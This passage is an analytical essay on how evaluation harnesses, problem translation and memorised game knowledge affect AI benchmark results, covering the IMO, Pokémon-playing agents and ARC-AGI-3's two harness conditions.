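In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini was given the official IMO problems in natural language and wrote its proofs in natural language. The IMO's president confirmed that it scored 35 out of 42, according to Dawn (2025), and OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model. OpenAI had declined the organisers' offer of a version of the contest in Lean because it was working on reasoning in natural language, according to a post by its researcher Noam Brown that Willison reproduces. Both companies' systems solved every problem but the last. The problems they solved included one in geometry, a subject for which Google had needed a separate language and engine the year before.

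Google's two entries differed in several ways:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini |
| Problems as received | Lean and a geometry language | Official text |
| Checking of proofs during the search | Lean or the geometry engine | The model's own reasoning |
| Time | Up to three days per problem | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Score | 28 | 35 |

The 2025 result is good evidence that an AI system no longer needed people to translate olympiad problems. We can infer very little from it about how many points translation was worth in 2024, because so much else changed. The models and their training were different. The time limit became stricter, but a system can run many lines of reasoning in parallel, so less time doesn't necessarily mean less computation. The two years also had different problems, and the seven-point difference is the value of only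 one problem. Contestants needed 29 points for gold in 2024 and 35 in 2025, which suggests that most of the 2025 paper was easier, at least for people.

The text alone didn't guarantee a good score either, since publicly available models given the same 2025 problems in English fell short of a bronze medal in an outside evaluation. Google's 2025 announcement said that the company had also given Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on how to approach olympiad questions. This was a form of elicitation that contestants could get only from their training beforehand.

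A cleaner experiment would give one model the same problems in both forms, with the same computing budget and no checker. A second comparison could add the checker. Without these comparisons, a higher score in Lean could come from the clearer statement or from the checker's feedback.

Proofs written in ordinary language are harder to check. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* imagines having to spend hours on every line of a stranger's proof, whereas a proof assistant such as Lean could check the logic automatically. At the olympiad, expert graders do this work, so letting the model write prose meant that people no longer had to translate the problem but had to do more of the checking themselves.

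In July 2026, RedNote's dots-note-3.0 became the first AI model to score 42 out of 42 at the maths Olympiad, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. Companies received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam, and the companies had to submit solutions within a set time. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, RedNote said that the rules prohibited any human intervention during the test and that the organisers graded the solutions. These rules make it much harder for an evaluator to help a model with a particular problem, but they can't rule out help with olympiad problems in general.

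### Machine formalisation and research questions

AlphaProof's training already depended on machine formalisation. Experts had written far too few problems in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues used the automatic formaliser to turn about a million ordinary-language problems into about 80 million formal ones, including multiple versions of each. Many of these probably didn't match the originals, but that mattered little for training because AlphaProof could still learn from trying to prove or disprove them.

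A mistranslation matters a great deal in a test, because the system may get credit for solving a different problem. To improve the formaliser, the researchers had AlphaProof try to prove that machine translations were equivalent to an expert's, then trained the formaliser on the translations that passed. This automates the comparison, but only for problems an expert has already translated.

Someone still needs to check that the formal statement of a new problem means what it should, because Lean can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement it was given. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line, but research mathematics can be much harder to state. In the discussion Wieser started in 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that even stating the interesting theorems in his own area was well beyond Lean, which still lacked many of the definitions.

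Kim Morrison, another participant, expected AI to help first with smaller questions. A mathematician working on a big problem often thinks of a minor statement that looks true and would probably help, and they could ask the system to prove it. The mathematician would still choose the question, and recognising which statement would help may be a good part of the work.

If people also supply the method, it becomes harder to tell how much of a discovery is due to the AI. The search for elliptic curves of high rank is an example. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians are especially interested in solutions where x and y are fractions or whole numbers. A line through two such solutions usually meets the curve at a third, so a few solutions can generate many others. The rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate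 all the others.

In August 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found an elliptic curve of rank at least 29, beating the record of 28 set in 2006, as Diehl notes in *New Rank 29 Elliptic Curve*.

Suppose an AI system finds a curve of higher rank with a search technique that mathematicians developed. The technique would have guided the search, and more computing power could account for part of the gain. To isolate the AI's share, someone would have to run the same technique with the same amount of computing power but without AI. That comparison still would not test whether a model could have invented the technique.

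People might also supply the question but not the method. Suppose a physicist gives a model some unpublished calculations to do, having already decided what to calculate and which assumptions to make. This is the same kind of help BACON got when it was given the right variables, but more of it, although the model would still have to work out the method itself. A high score would show that the model can do such calculations once someone has posed them, but not how often it would pick a calculation worth doing.

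## Pokémon: screen text, maps and pathfinding tools

A translator can put an olympiad problem into Lean once, but an agent playing a video game needs a new description of its situation after every action, often for tens of thousands of actions. The harness can therefore help the agent at many more points. The best-known test of this kind uses Pokémon, a series of children's games that began in 1996. The player explores a region, catches creatures and trains them to fight. To reach the final champions, the player has to beat eight gym leaders, each of whom awards a badge.

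In February 2025, Anthropic used Pokémon Red to demonstrate Claude's progress, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master*. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude took 35,000 actions to complete a small section of the game, and that its predecessor had failed to leave the starting location. Researchers have also beaten Pokémon Red with a neural network trained only on that game, so the interest is in whether a general-purpose model can do it.

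A child can make almost any single decision in Pokémon, but a model playing the game has to read a small, blocky screen, remember where it has been and stick to a plan for days. NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* quotes the games researcher Julian Togelius, who puts reading the screen first: "What do these pixels mean?" An evaluator who tells the model what the screen shows removes much of the difficulty.

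### The harnesses for Claude and Gemini

David Hershey of Anthropic created the Claude livestream. Joel Zhang, an independent developer with no connection to Google, then set one up for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played Pokémon Blue, a game nearly identical to the one Claude played. OpenAI's models later had a stream too.

Karten and colleagues compare these systems by their state representation (the information the model receives about the game), tools, memory, feedback (how the system detects whether its actions are working) and fine-tuning (extra training for the task).

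| | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, besides the screenshot | Location, walkable squares, team statistics | Location, team statistics, money, colours of squares | Positions of objects, properties of squares, where the player can walk |
| Tools | Pathfinder, knowledge base | Buttons, a small map it builds itself | Pathfinder agent, running code, tools it writes itself |
| Memory | Summaries in files, knowledge base | Goal tracker, notepad | Notepad, map markers, "mental map" |
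| Feedback | Acts, then observes the result | Varied | Varied |
| Fine-tuning | None | None | None |

The Gemini column seems to describe a later version than the one that first finished the game. In June 2025, Zhang's project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), still listed letting Gemini write notes as an idea for the future.

The state information came largely from the emulator, the program that runs the game on a computer. The emulator stores the player's exact position and the contents of every square, which a harness can pass to the model as text. Gemini's harness passed on more of this information than Claude's. According to one viewer who followed both streams, it labelled the small trees that a player can cut down to open a path, whereas Claude had to spot them in the screenshot. Both harnesses drew a grid over the screenshot so that the model could refer to squares by their coordinates.

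Gemini also received a text map that filled in as it explored. Zhang didn't consider this cheating, because people build mental maps as they play and language models of the time could not. This argument is reasonable if the evaluator wants to test planning or battles, but the map gives the model part of the answer if the evaluator wants to test whether it can find its way around.

Navigation is harder to compare because Claude's harness did more of the route calculation, while Gemini's supplied more of the map. Claude could name a square on the screen, and ordinary software would walk the character there. Gemini had no such tool, so it had to plot its own route or call the Pathfinder, a second copy of Gemini instructed to plan a path by reasoning alone. But the Pathfinder could plan a route across a whole explored map, while Claude's tool reached only to the edge of the screen. *DeepMind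 Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) notes that the Pathfinder worked from a structured description in XML, a text format for data.

Zhang's harness also compacted Gemini's history about once every 100 actions. This saved money and may also have made Gemini play better. Once its history grew well past 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans, even though it did very well on tests of finding facts in long texts.

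### Why the two runs could not rank the models

In spring 2025, Gemini got nearly twice as far as Claude with about a third as many actions (roughly 68,000 against 215,000). Julian Bradshaw compared the streams in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* and concluded that nobody could tell from this which model was better.

One reason was that Zhang was still changing the harness while Gemini played. Gemini got stuck in a maze in an enemy hideout and solved it after Zhang added the Pathfinder. When Gemini had trouble with boulder puzzles near the end, Zhang added another copy of Gemini that specialised in them. Zhang gave no walkthroughs and says the only specific hint was that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, because of a bug in the game.

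Gemini finished on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model. Zhang then started again with the improved harness and promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system made progress impossible. Karten and colleagues report 406 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro, evidently for this second run. The better harness probably explains much of the reduction in time, since the first run included long periods before the useful tools existed. But Zhang had also switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

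To rank two models, an evaluator has to test each model with each representation, as in the invented scores for models A and B. The streams covered only two of the four combinations, Claude with Claude's harness and Gemini with Gemini's. Each combination was also run only once, in a game where luck matters. Gemini once failed a difficult area because its bag was full and it couldn't pick up an item it needed.

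A friend of Bradshaw's was trying models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the same harness. The friend's early impression was that the models' differences were fairly subtle, and that without a refined harness all of them struggled to get out of the first room. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the Gemini stream as a benchmark.

In August 2025, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* equates this to about seven days of play, against more than 15 for OpenAI's earlier o3. The 6,470 steps can't be compared directly with Claude's 35,000 actions because, as Karten and colleagues point out, the projects counted "steps", "actions" and "turns" without common definitions. A step probably means one decision by the model, which may include several button presses.

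### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues set up the PokéAgent Challenge to allow such comparisons. In its speedrunning track, an agent plays Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones. Every agent receives the screen and limited facts about its team. The game keeps running while the model reasons, so slow reasoning adds to the completion time. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the organisers' best speedrunner took 18 minutes.

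Without a harness, leading models completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got caught in dialogue loops. The models therefore needed some kind of harness, but comparing a full harness with almost none doesn't show which parts they needed. Removing the map, the memory and the planning tools one at a time would be more informative.

The organisers tested models in three coding harnesses (programs that let models work on software), Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and gave them tools for reading the game's state, pressing buttons and finding paths. The models still lost track of the game over thousands of decisions and often made wrong assumptions about their progress. The same models succeeded with the organisers' own harness, which has a central planner, specialised helpers for battles and puzzles, and a critic that reviews the results of actions.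 So a pathfinder alone wasn't enough, and long-term memory and planning seem to have made much of the difference. But the organisers built their harness for this game, so its advantage might not transfer to others.

Five models completed the route with the organisers' harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. GPT-5.2 was slower, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. These gaps can't come from one model having better tools, although a shared harness can suit some models better than others. The gaps also depend on the decision to keep the clock running. Gemini 3 Flash took less time than the larger Gemini 3 Pro but used more actions, so a test that paused the game and counted actions would have reversed their order.

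The challenge's other track, which consists only of battles, includes a few models on two harnesses. The scores below estimate each system's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent from the pool of language-model players. PokéChamp is an earlier harness that combines a model with a search through possible moves and replies:

| | PokéAgent harness | PokéChamp harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 13% | 42% |
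| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 25% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 33% | 41% |

Llama leads the smallest Gemma by 20 points on the PokéAgent harness but trails it by one point on PokéChamp. PokéChamp's search probably accounts for much of these weak models' performance, so the choice between them matters less there. But the model also matters, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% on the PokéAgent harness, where Gemma 3 1B scored 13%.

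The challenge also ran as a public competition in 2025. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries in the speedrunning track finished the route. The winner finished in 40 minutes. It used a language model to write scripts for parts of the game, then trained neural networks to play faster than the scripts. The fastest team that relied on a language model during play took 1 hour 29 minutes, and its harness read the walkable squares from the game's memory.

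A team called Deepest gave its agent no such map, reasoning that human players have to explore too. Its pathfinder used only squares the agent had already seen. But the team also wrote the agent a guidebook covering where to find its rival and which creature to choose for the first gym, and supplied pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart. The agent finished in 649 steps, the fewest of any team. An entry can therefore restrict one kind of help while providing plenty of another, and a label such as "no privileged game state" describes only the restriction.

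### Finishing the game from screenshots

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only screenshots. The harness supplied no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with such tools. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentioned that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness.

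By mid-2026, the best models could finish a whole game without software to read the screen for them. These results settle part of the argument from 2025, when the early streams gave people good reason to think language models would always need such software. The models still had a basic harness, so the results don't contradict the 0% that Karten and colleagues found for models with no harness.

Finishing the early part of the game no longer separates the leading models. In *SpeedrunBench* (October 2026), three models reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue, but they differed widely in speed, which the benchmark measures by counting the frames the game draws. At the Game Boy's rate of nearly 60 frames a second, Claude Opus 5 took about 45 minutes of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol about 79 and Grok 4.6 about 133. The human record is about 11 minutes.

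### A walkthrough in the model's memory

Anthropic didn't publish its harness code, the number of attempts or the cost, so Qingze Hu built a similar harness and described the result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). The replication was a single run and covered only the first of the game's eight badges.

Hu first examined nine well-known open-source harnesses for Pokémon and found that only one gave the model screenshots alone. Some of the others were described as using only the screen but added coordinates from the game's memory to every prompt. In one harness, the screenshot never reached the model.

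In Hu's own harness, Fable 5 received one screenshot per turn and the text of its own notes. It could press buttons and rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the conversation with the model's own summary. The game was a Chinese fan translation of FireRed and ran without pausing. Fable 5 won the first badge on turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40, and had reached the next route when the run ended at 2,000 turns. This supports Anthropic's claim about the harness, at least for the opening of the game.

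Hu then read the logs. At turn 78, just after choosing its first creature, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander. It also planned to go to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The game didn't produce the parcel until turn 219, so the model could not have learned about it from the screen. The notes and reasoning also used English place names throughout, although the game showed them in Chinese.

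Hu had instructed the model in the prompt to trust only the screen and its notes, not its memory of Pokémon games. That instruction could discourage Fable 5 from acting on a memory that contradicted the screen, but it couldn't remove the model's knowledge of the plot. Models' accounts of their own reasoning can be unreliable, so Hu is right to put more weight on the parcel, which is evidence regardless of how the model described its reasoning.

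So the model had a walkthrough even though the evaluator withheld one. Something similar happened openly in 2025, when Zhang withheld an external walkthrough from Gemini to keep the test fair. The harness still included a "Guidance Gemini" that reviewed the play every 25 turns and used its training data to suggest what to do next, though Zhang warned that this advice was often wrong. A model that remembered the game more accurately would need less help from the harness, and a better score could come from that memory as well as from better vision.

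It's harder to say how much its memory of FireRed helped Fable 5. A player who knows about Oak's Parcel knows where to go next but not how to get around a fence. Hu tried the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese, and in 763 turns the model never got past one early route, despite three fresh starts. It knew Crystal's broad plot, but in less detail than FireRed's. Hu concludes that the model's fluency depended on its memory and not on its vision, since its vision was the same in both games. The comparison doesn't establish this, because Crystal came out on an older console with a smaller screen and different graphics, and the route may have an awkward layout.

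### Games without a walkthrough

In a follow-up, *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu gave Fable 5 a fan-made game in which the player joins Team Rocket, the villains of the official games. A Chinese translation came out in January 2026, and Hu believes the game is essentially absent from the model's training data. This was again one run with the same harness and the same limit of 2,000 turns:

| | FireRed | Team Rocket game |
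|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need to get as far | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Text the model generated | 513,000 tokens | 921,000 tokens |
| Times it wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |

Fable 5 got about a third as far by Hu's estimate, while writing almost twice as much. After losing a battle to another recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. Its main difficulty was navigation. At turn 456 it stood in front of a Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their creatures, and walked past it. At turn 1,570 it received a quest that led there, and near the end of the run it was still guessing where the building was.

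By then, the model had invented its own map notation and was keeping a map in its notes. Zhang's harness had given Gemini a text map automatically in 2025, and a similar map might well have saved Fable 5 several hundred turns. Hu deliberately left that feature out to see what the model could do alone.

The comparison doesn't reliably measure how much the missing walkthrough mattered. Hu points out that the fan-made game begins in a maze much harder than FireRed's first town, so both the layout and the model's knowledge changed. Luck could also have a large effect, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run in the PokéAgent Challenge took more than three times as long as its fastest. Hu plans to rearrange FireRed's map and leave the rest of the game unchanged. If the model then does much worse, and the new map is no harder for someone who has never played, the memorised geography must have mattered.

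A larger study gives similar evidence. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) quizzed leading models on how to make progress in several Pokémon games. The models were nearly perfect on official games such as Pokémon Red but scored below 30% on two fan-made games with new regions and rules. The researchers then built an agent with layered planning and a memory for text and images, but it failed to obtain its first Pokémon in either fan-made game.

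Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. Ashok and colleagues also gave models 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games, such as triggering a switch with a bomb. These tasks start in the right place and state the goal, so they need little or no knowledge of the plot. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best with 49.3%, and its failures often involved misjudging positions on the screen. The three commercial models tested were small and fast, so Fable 5 might do considerably better.

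### Letting the model build its own harness

One way to keep a harness or a memorised walkthrough from hiding a model's weaknesses is to start without either. Zhang, Karten and others designed Continual Harness, which begins with no hand-made tools for the game and no record of earlier play. The model builds these up as it plays.

*Continual Harness* (Feng, Karten and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can edit its own instructions, a store of facts, a set of short programs called skills, and specialised helpers. After a certain number of steps, a separate call to a model, the Refiner, rereads the record of play and corrects all four without restarting the game. Feng, Karten and colleagues report that in Pokémon Red and Emerald, this method got through early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-built harness.

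A pathfinder that a model writes during the test is the model's own work, as were GPT-4's programs for the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, unlike Claude's navigator in 2025. People still helped by designing the four editable parts and the Refiner, but that help is general, closer to giving someone a notebook than a map. Tests on Pokémon Red and Emerald can't establish how far it transfers, because the model may have memorised both games.

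Feng and colleagues therefore tried it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro with Continual Harness and with Hermes, another harness that can save skills:

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions per completed level, compared with people | 1.48 times as many | 15.30 times as many |
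| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |

Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness but scored much lower because the scoring rewards efficiency. With Continual Harness, 62% of the actions came from saved skills, while the model using Hermes kept writing useful programs but hardly ever saved them.

The last two rows exaggerate the difference. Feng and colleagues stopped a game under Continual Harness once the model had used more than five times as many actions as a person on one level, while Hermes could continue to 10,000 actions. Only Hermes could therefore have very slow successes, which raise the average and the cost. The gap in scores is more convincing, since stopping early gave Continual Harness fewer chances to complete levels. Both systems used the same model on games with no walkthrough to remember, so most of the gap is probably due to the harness.

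## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, two scores

The puzzle games on which Continual Harness outscored Hermes come from ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026 as the successor to its static grid puzzles. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one of ARC Prize's two harnesses and 99.9% with the other. The harnesses differed mainly in how much of its earlier reasoning and play the model could still use, and neither gave it hints about the games.

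### The games and the score

Each game has at least six levels, played on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo an action or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a game called FT09, in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours should match a reference colour and which should differ from it. Clicking a tile changes its colour. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once.

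According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers kept letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

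A language model receives each grid as text. The launch instructions told it only that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

The score compares the model's actions with those of a typical first-time player who completed the level. ARC Prize divides the human number by the model's number and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the model took 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the model gets 0.01, or 1%, for that level. Taking twice as many actions as the person gives 25%. (The 1% case is only an illustration, because official tests stop a model once it has used about five times the human number. A completed level is therefore worth at least roughly 4%.)

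Later levels count more. In a six-level game the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so a model that plays the first two levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 3/21, or 14.3%. The last level is worth 28.6%. A model that plays well at first but loses track of what it has learned will therefore score badly.

Only actions in the game count toward the score, so a model can reason for an hour or simulate thousands of moves in code without lowering it. This makes the test unusually sensitive to harnesses that help a model plan.

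### Why ARC Prize excluded tailored harnesses

The designers didn't want to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for their games. To demonstrate the problem, they released a harness that replays human solutions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists what is evidently the same program, called Human Intelligence Harness, with a score of 95.3% on the public games.

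They also had experimental evidence. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses, gave the researchers access to only three of the public games, and then tried the harnesses on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let a model write Python code to search the record of its earlier actions. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

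ARC Prize concluded that models could read the text grids well enough, since the same model had scored 97.1% on TR87 with the same format. That seems right, at least for that game. Its other conclusion, that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games, is much less convincing. TR87 isn't one of the three games that the paper lists as available to the researchers, so the 97.1% looks like a success on an unseen game. Two games are also too few to tell how often such a harness would work.

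The failure on BP35 may have been due mostly to the model. Four Duke researchers later built a harness on the same principle, described in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). With the newer Claude Fable 5, this harness averaged 97.4% on the 25 public games, counting the better of up to two attempts at each. That average requires a score of at least 35% on BP35, even with perfect scores on the other 24 games. By then, though, the researchers had access to all the public games.

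ARC Prize decided to use no harness for its official leaderboard, and at launch no model scored above 0.5%. In practice, "no harness" meant a minimal one, because some program still had to send the grids to the model, carry out its actions and determine how much of the history to keep. The amount of history kept mattered a great deal.

### OpenAI's objection

At first, ARC Prize attributed the low scores to the models. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays from the two models, which both scored below 0.5%. The models often noticed what a key did but didn't work out how that helped them win. They also mistook the games for familiar ones. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

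In July 2026, OpenAI reviewed attempts by its newer GPT-5.6 Sol and blamed two features of the harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at every turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a grid takes 4,096 characters, so the history had room for about 42 grids, while a full game can easily take 200 actions.

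The lost reasoning may explain some of what ARC Prize saw. A player who forgets their reasoning after every move would probably keep reconsidering what kind of game they were playing, as GPT-5.5 did. The other model, Opus 4.7, more often settled on a false theory and acted on it, which lost reasoning explains less well.

OpenAI then kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and it reported only the combined effect of the two changes. But it already used both settings in its own products, and neither contained any information about the games. For comparison, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

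The two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, roughly tripling it. Sol's official leaderboard score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so using it as the baseline would wrongly make the increase look nearly fivefold. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem, because the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports is also an official leaderboard score. Scores from the two sets can't be reliably converted. The April paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

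François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's argument. The Decoder reports that he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, even if they differed between companies, as long as the settings and costs were clear. This rule depends on what the harness's designer knew. Whether a clearer picture or a hint about colours gives away the chessboard proof is a similar question.

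### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize now tests models under two conditions. The Standard harness is the same for every company and keeps only a model's visible replies, including any notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own method of managing long conversations. For OpenAI's models, this means keeping the hidden reasoning and using compaction.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games (costs are to the nearest thousand dollars):

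| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

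Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Changing the effort level moved the Standard score by up to 45 points, while all six Provider Adapter scores fall within about three points of each other. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% probably means little.

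The bottom row is the most informative because switching to the Provider Adapter raised the score by more than 61 points even with reasoning set to "none". If that setting really switches off private reasoning, the adapter had hardly any to preserve, so most of the gain presumably came from better handling of old turns. With the Standard harness, the model also scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on the low setting does so privately and loses that work.

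If so, a common interface isn't equally fair to every model. A model that puts most of its reasoning in its replies loses less than one that keeps its reasoning hidden, even if the two are equally good at working out the rules.

ARC Prize argues for publishing both scores because they measure different things. The Standard score compares models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

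This is a reasonable policy, but the comparison with people is a reason to prefer the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize says it tries to use the same procedure for human and AI test-takers, and people remember their thoughts from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. The Standard harness also tests how well a model decides what to write down when everything else will be lost. That skill is worth measuring, but a low score could come from poor notes rather than difficulty learning the games.

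Publishing two scores also makes it easy to compare the wrong ones. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that TNW's own coverage had done the same. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still a huge improvement, and the change of harness can't explain it.

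*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider adapter by December. Scores under that condition can no longer separate the best models.

### Facts that cannot be seen again

Losing old turns doesn't necessarily hurt the model's play. The model doesn't need a record of a wall that is still on the screen, but a rule it worked out on level 2 may not be visible anywhere on level 5. The model can rediscover the rule by experimenting, but every experiment uses actions and lowers the score.

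Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested this difference directly. In each artificial task, a model saw a fact, worked through some routine steps, and then had to pick the fact from ten options. In some tasks it could look the fact up again. One harness kept the full history and another kept only the most recent turns, by which time the fact had disappeared. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 200:

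| Model and history | Fact can be looked up | Fact cannot be seen again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, full | 200 | 200 |
| GPT-6 Luna, recent turns only | 200 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, full | 198 | 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, recent turns only | 200 | 0 |

Removing the old turns didn't change Luna's score when it could look the fact up, but lowered it by 92.5 percentage points when it couldn't. Haiku scored lower than Luna only because it declined to answer instead of guessing, which would give a score of about 20%.

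The right-hand column is unsurprising, as Lencevicius acknowledges, because no model can use a fact that has been erased. The main finding is in the left-hand column, where both models noticed that something was missing and looked it up. An evaluator who tested only tasks of that kind could wrongly conclude that dropping old turns is harmless.

Luna recovered a little of the loss, rising from 7.5% to 28.5%, when the instructions invited it to include in its replies any information to carry forward. Its notes contained the needed fact in 21.5% of the tasks, and it used the fact in all of them. The difficulty was predicting what would matter later. When the harness combined this invitation with summaries of old turns, Luna succeeded on 92% of the tasks where it had worked the fact out from clues, but on only 43% of those where it had just seen the fact. Perhaps working a fact out makes Luna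 more likely to treat it as worth keeping.

Dropping turns also cost more money. Providers charge less for text that is unchanged since the last request, and removing the start of a conversation cancels much of that discount. In these tasks, running Luna with the shortened history used fewer tokens but cost about three to four times as much. This may partly explain why Astra's Standard runs were more expensive than its Provider Adapter runs, although Astra also used more tokens with the Standard harness.

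### Breaking the gap into steps

Lencevicius also took apart the gap between ARC Prize's two harnesses, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. The runs began with something very close to the Standard harness and moved to the Provider Adapter in three steps. These are the scores in per cent:

| Harness | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, invites notes | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
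| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 100 | 100 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, no invitation | 18.1 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: as above, but returns the model's reasoning | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

Replacing dropped turns with summaries raised the mean from 9 to 63. This closed 86% of the gap without sending any private reasoning back to the model. Removing the invitation to take notes then lowered the mean to 36, and sending the reasoning back raised it to 72.

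The 36-point gain in the last step measures the value of retained reasoning only for a model that wasn't invited to take notes. If notes and retained reasoning preserve much the same information, the gain might have been far smaller for a model that was already invited to take notes. Lencevicius didn't test that combination.

The larger problem is that only one run counts for each harness and game. The Standard harness's first run on FT09 scored 58.2% but was slow enough to trigger a repeat under the study's rules. The repeat was just as slow and scored 18.1%. On the same game, the harness with summaries and no invitation scored 28.6%, 71.4% and 18.1% in three runs. The last one counts because Lencevicius changed a setting after seeing the earlier runs fail. If the 71.4% run counted instead, returning the reasoning would account for 35% of the gap rather than 57%.

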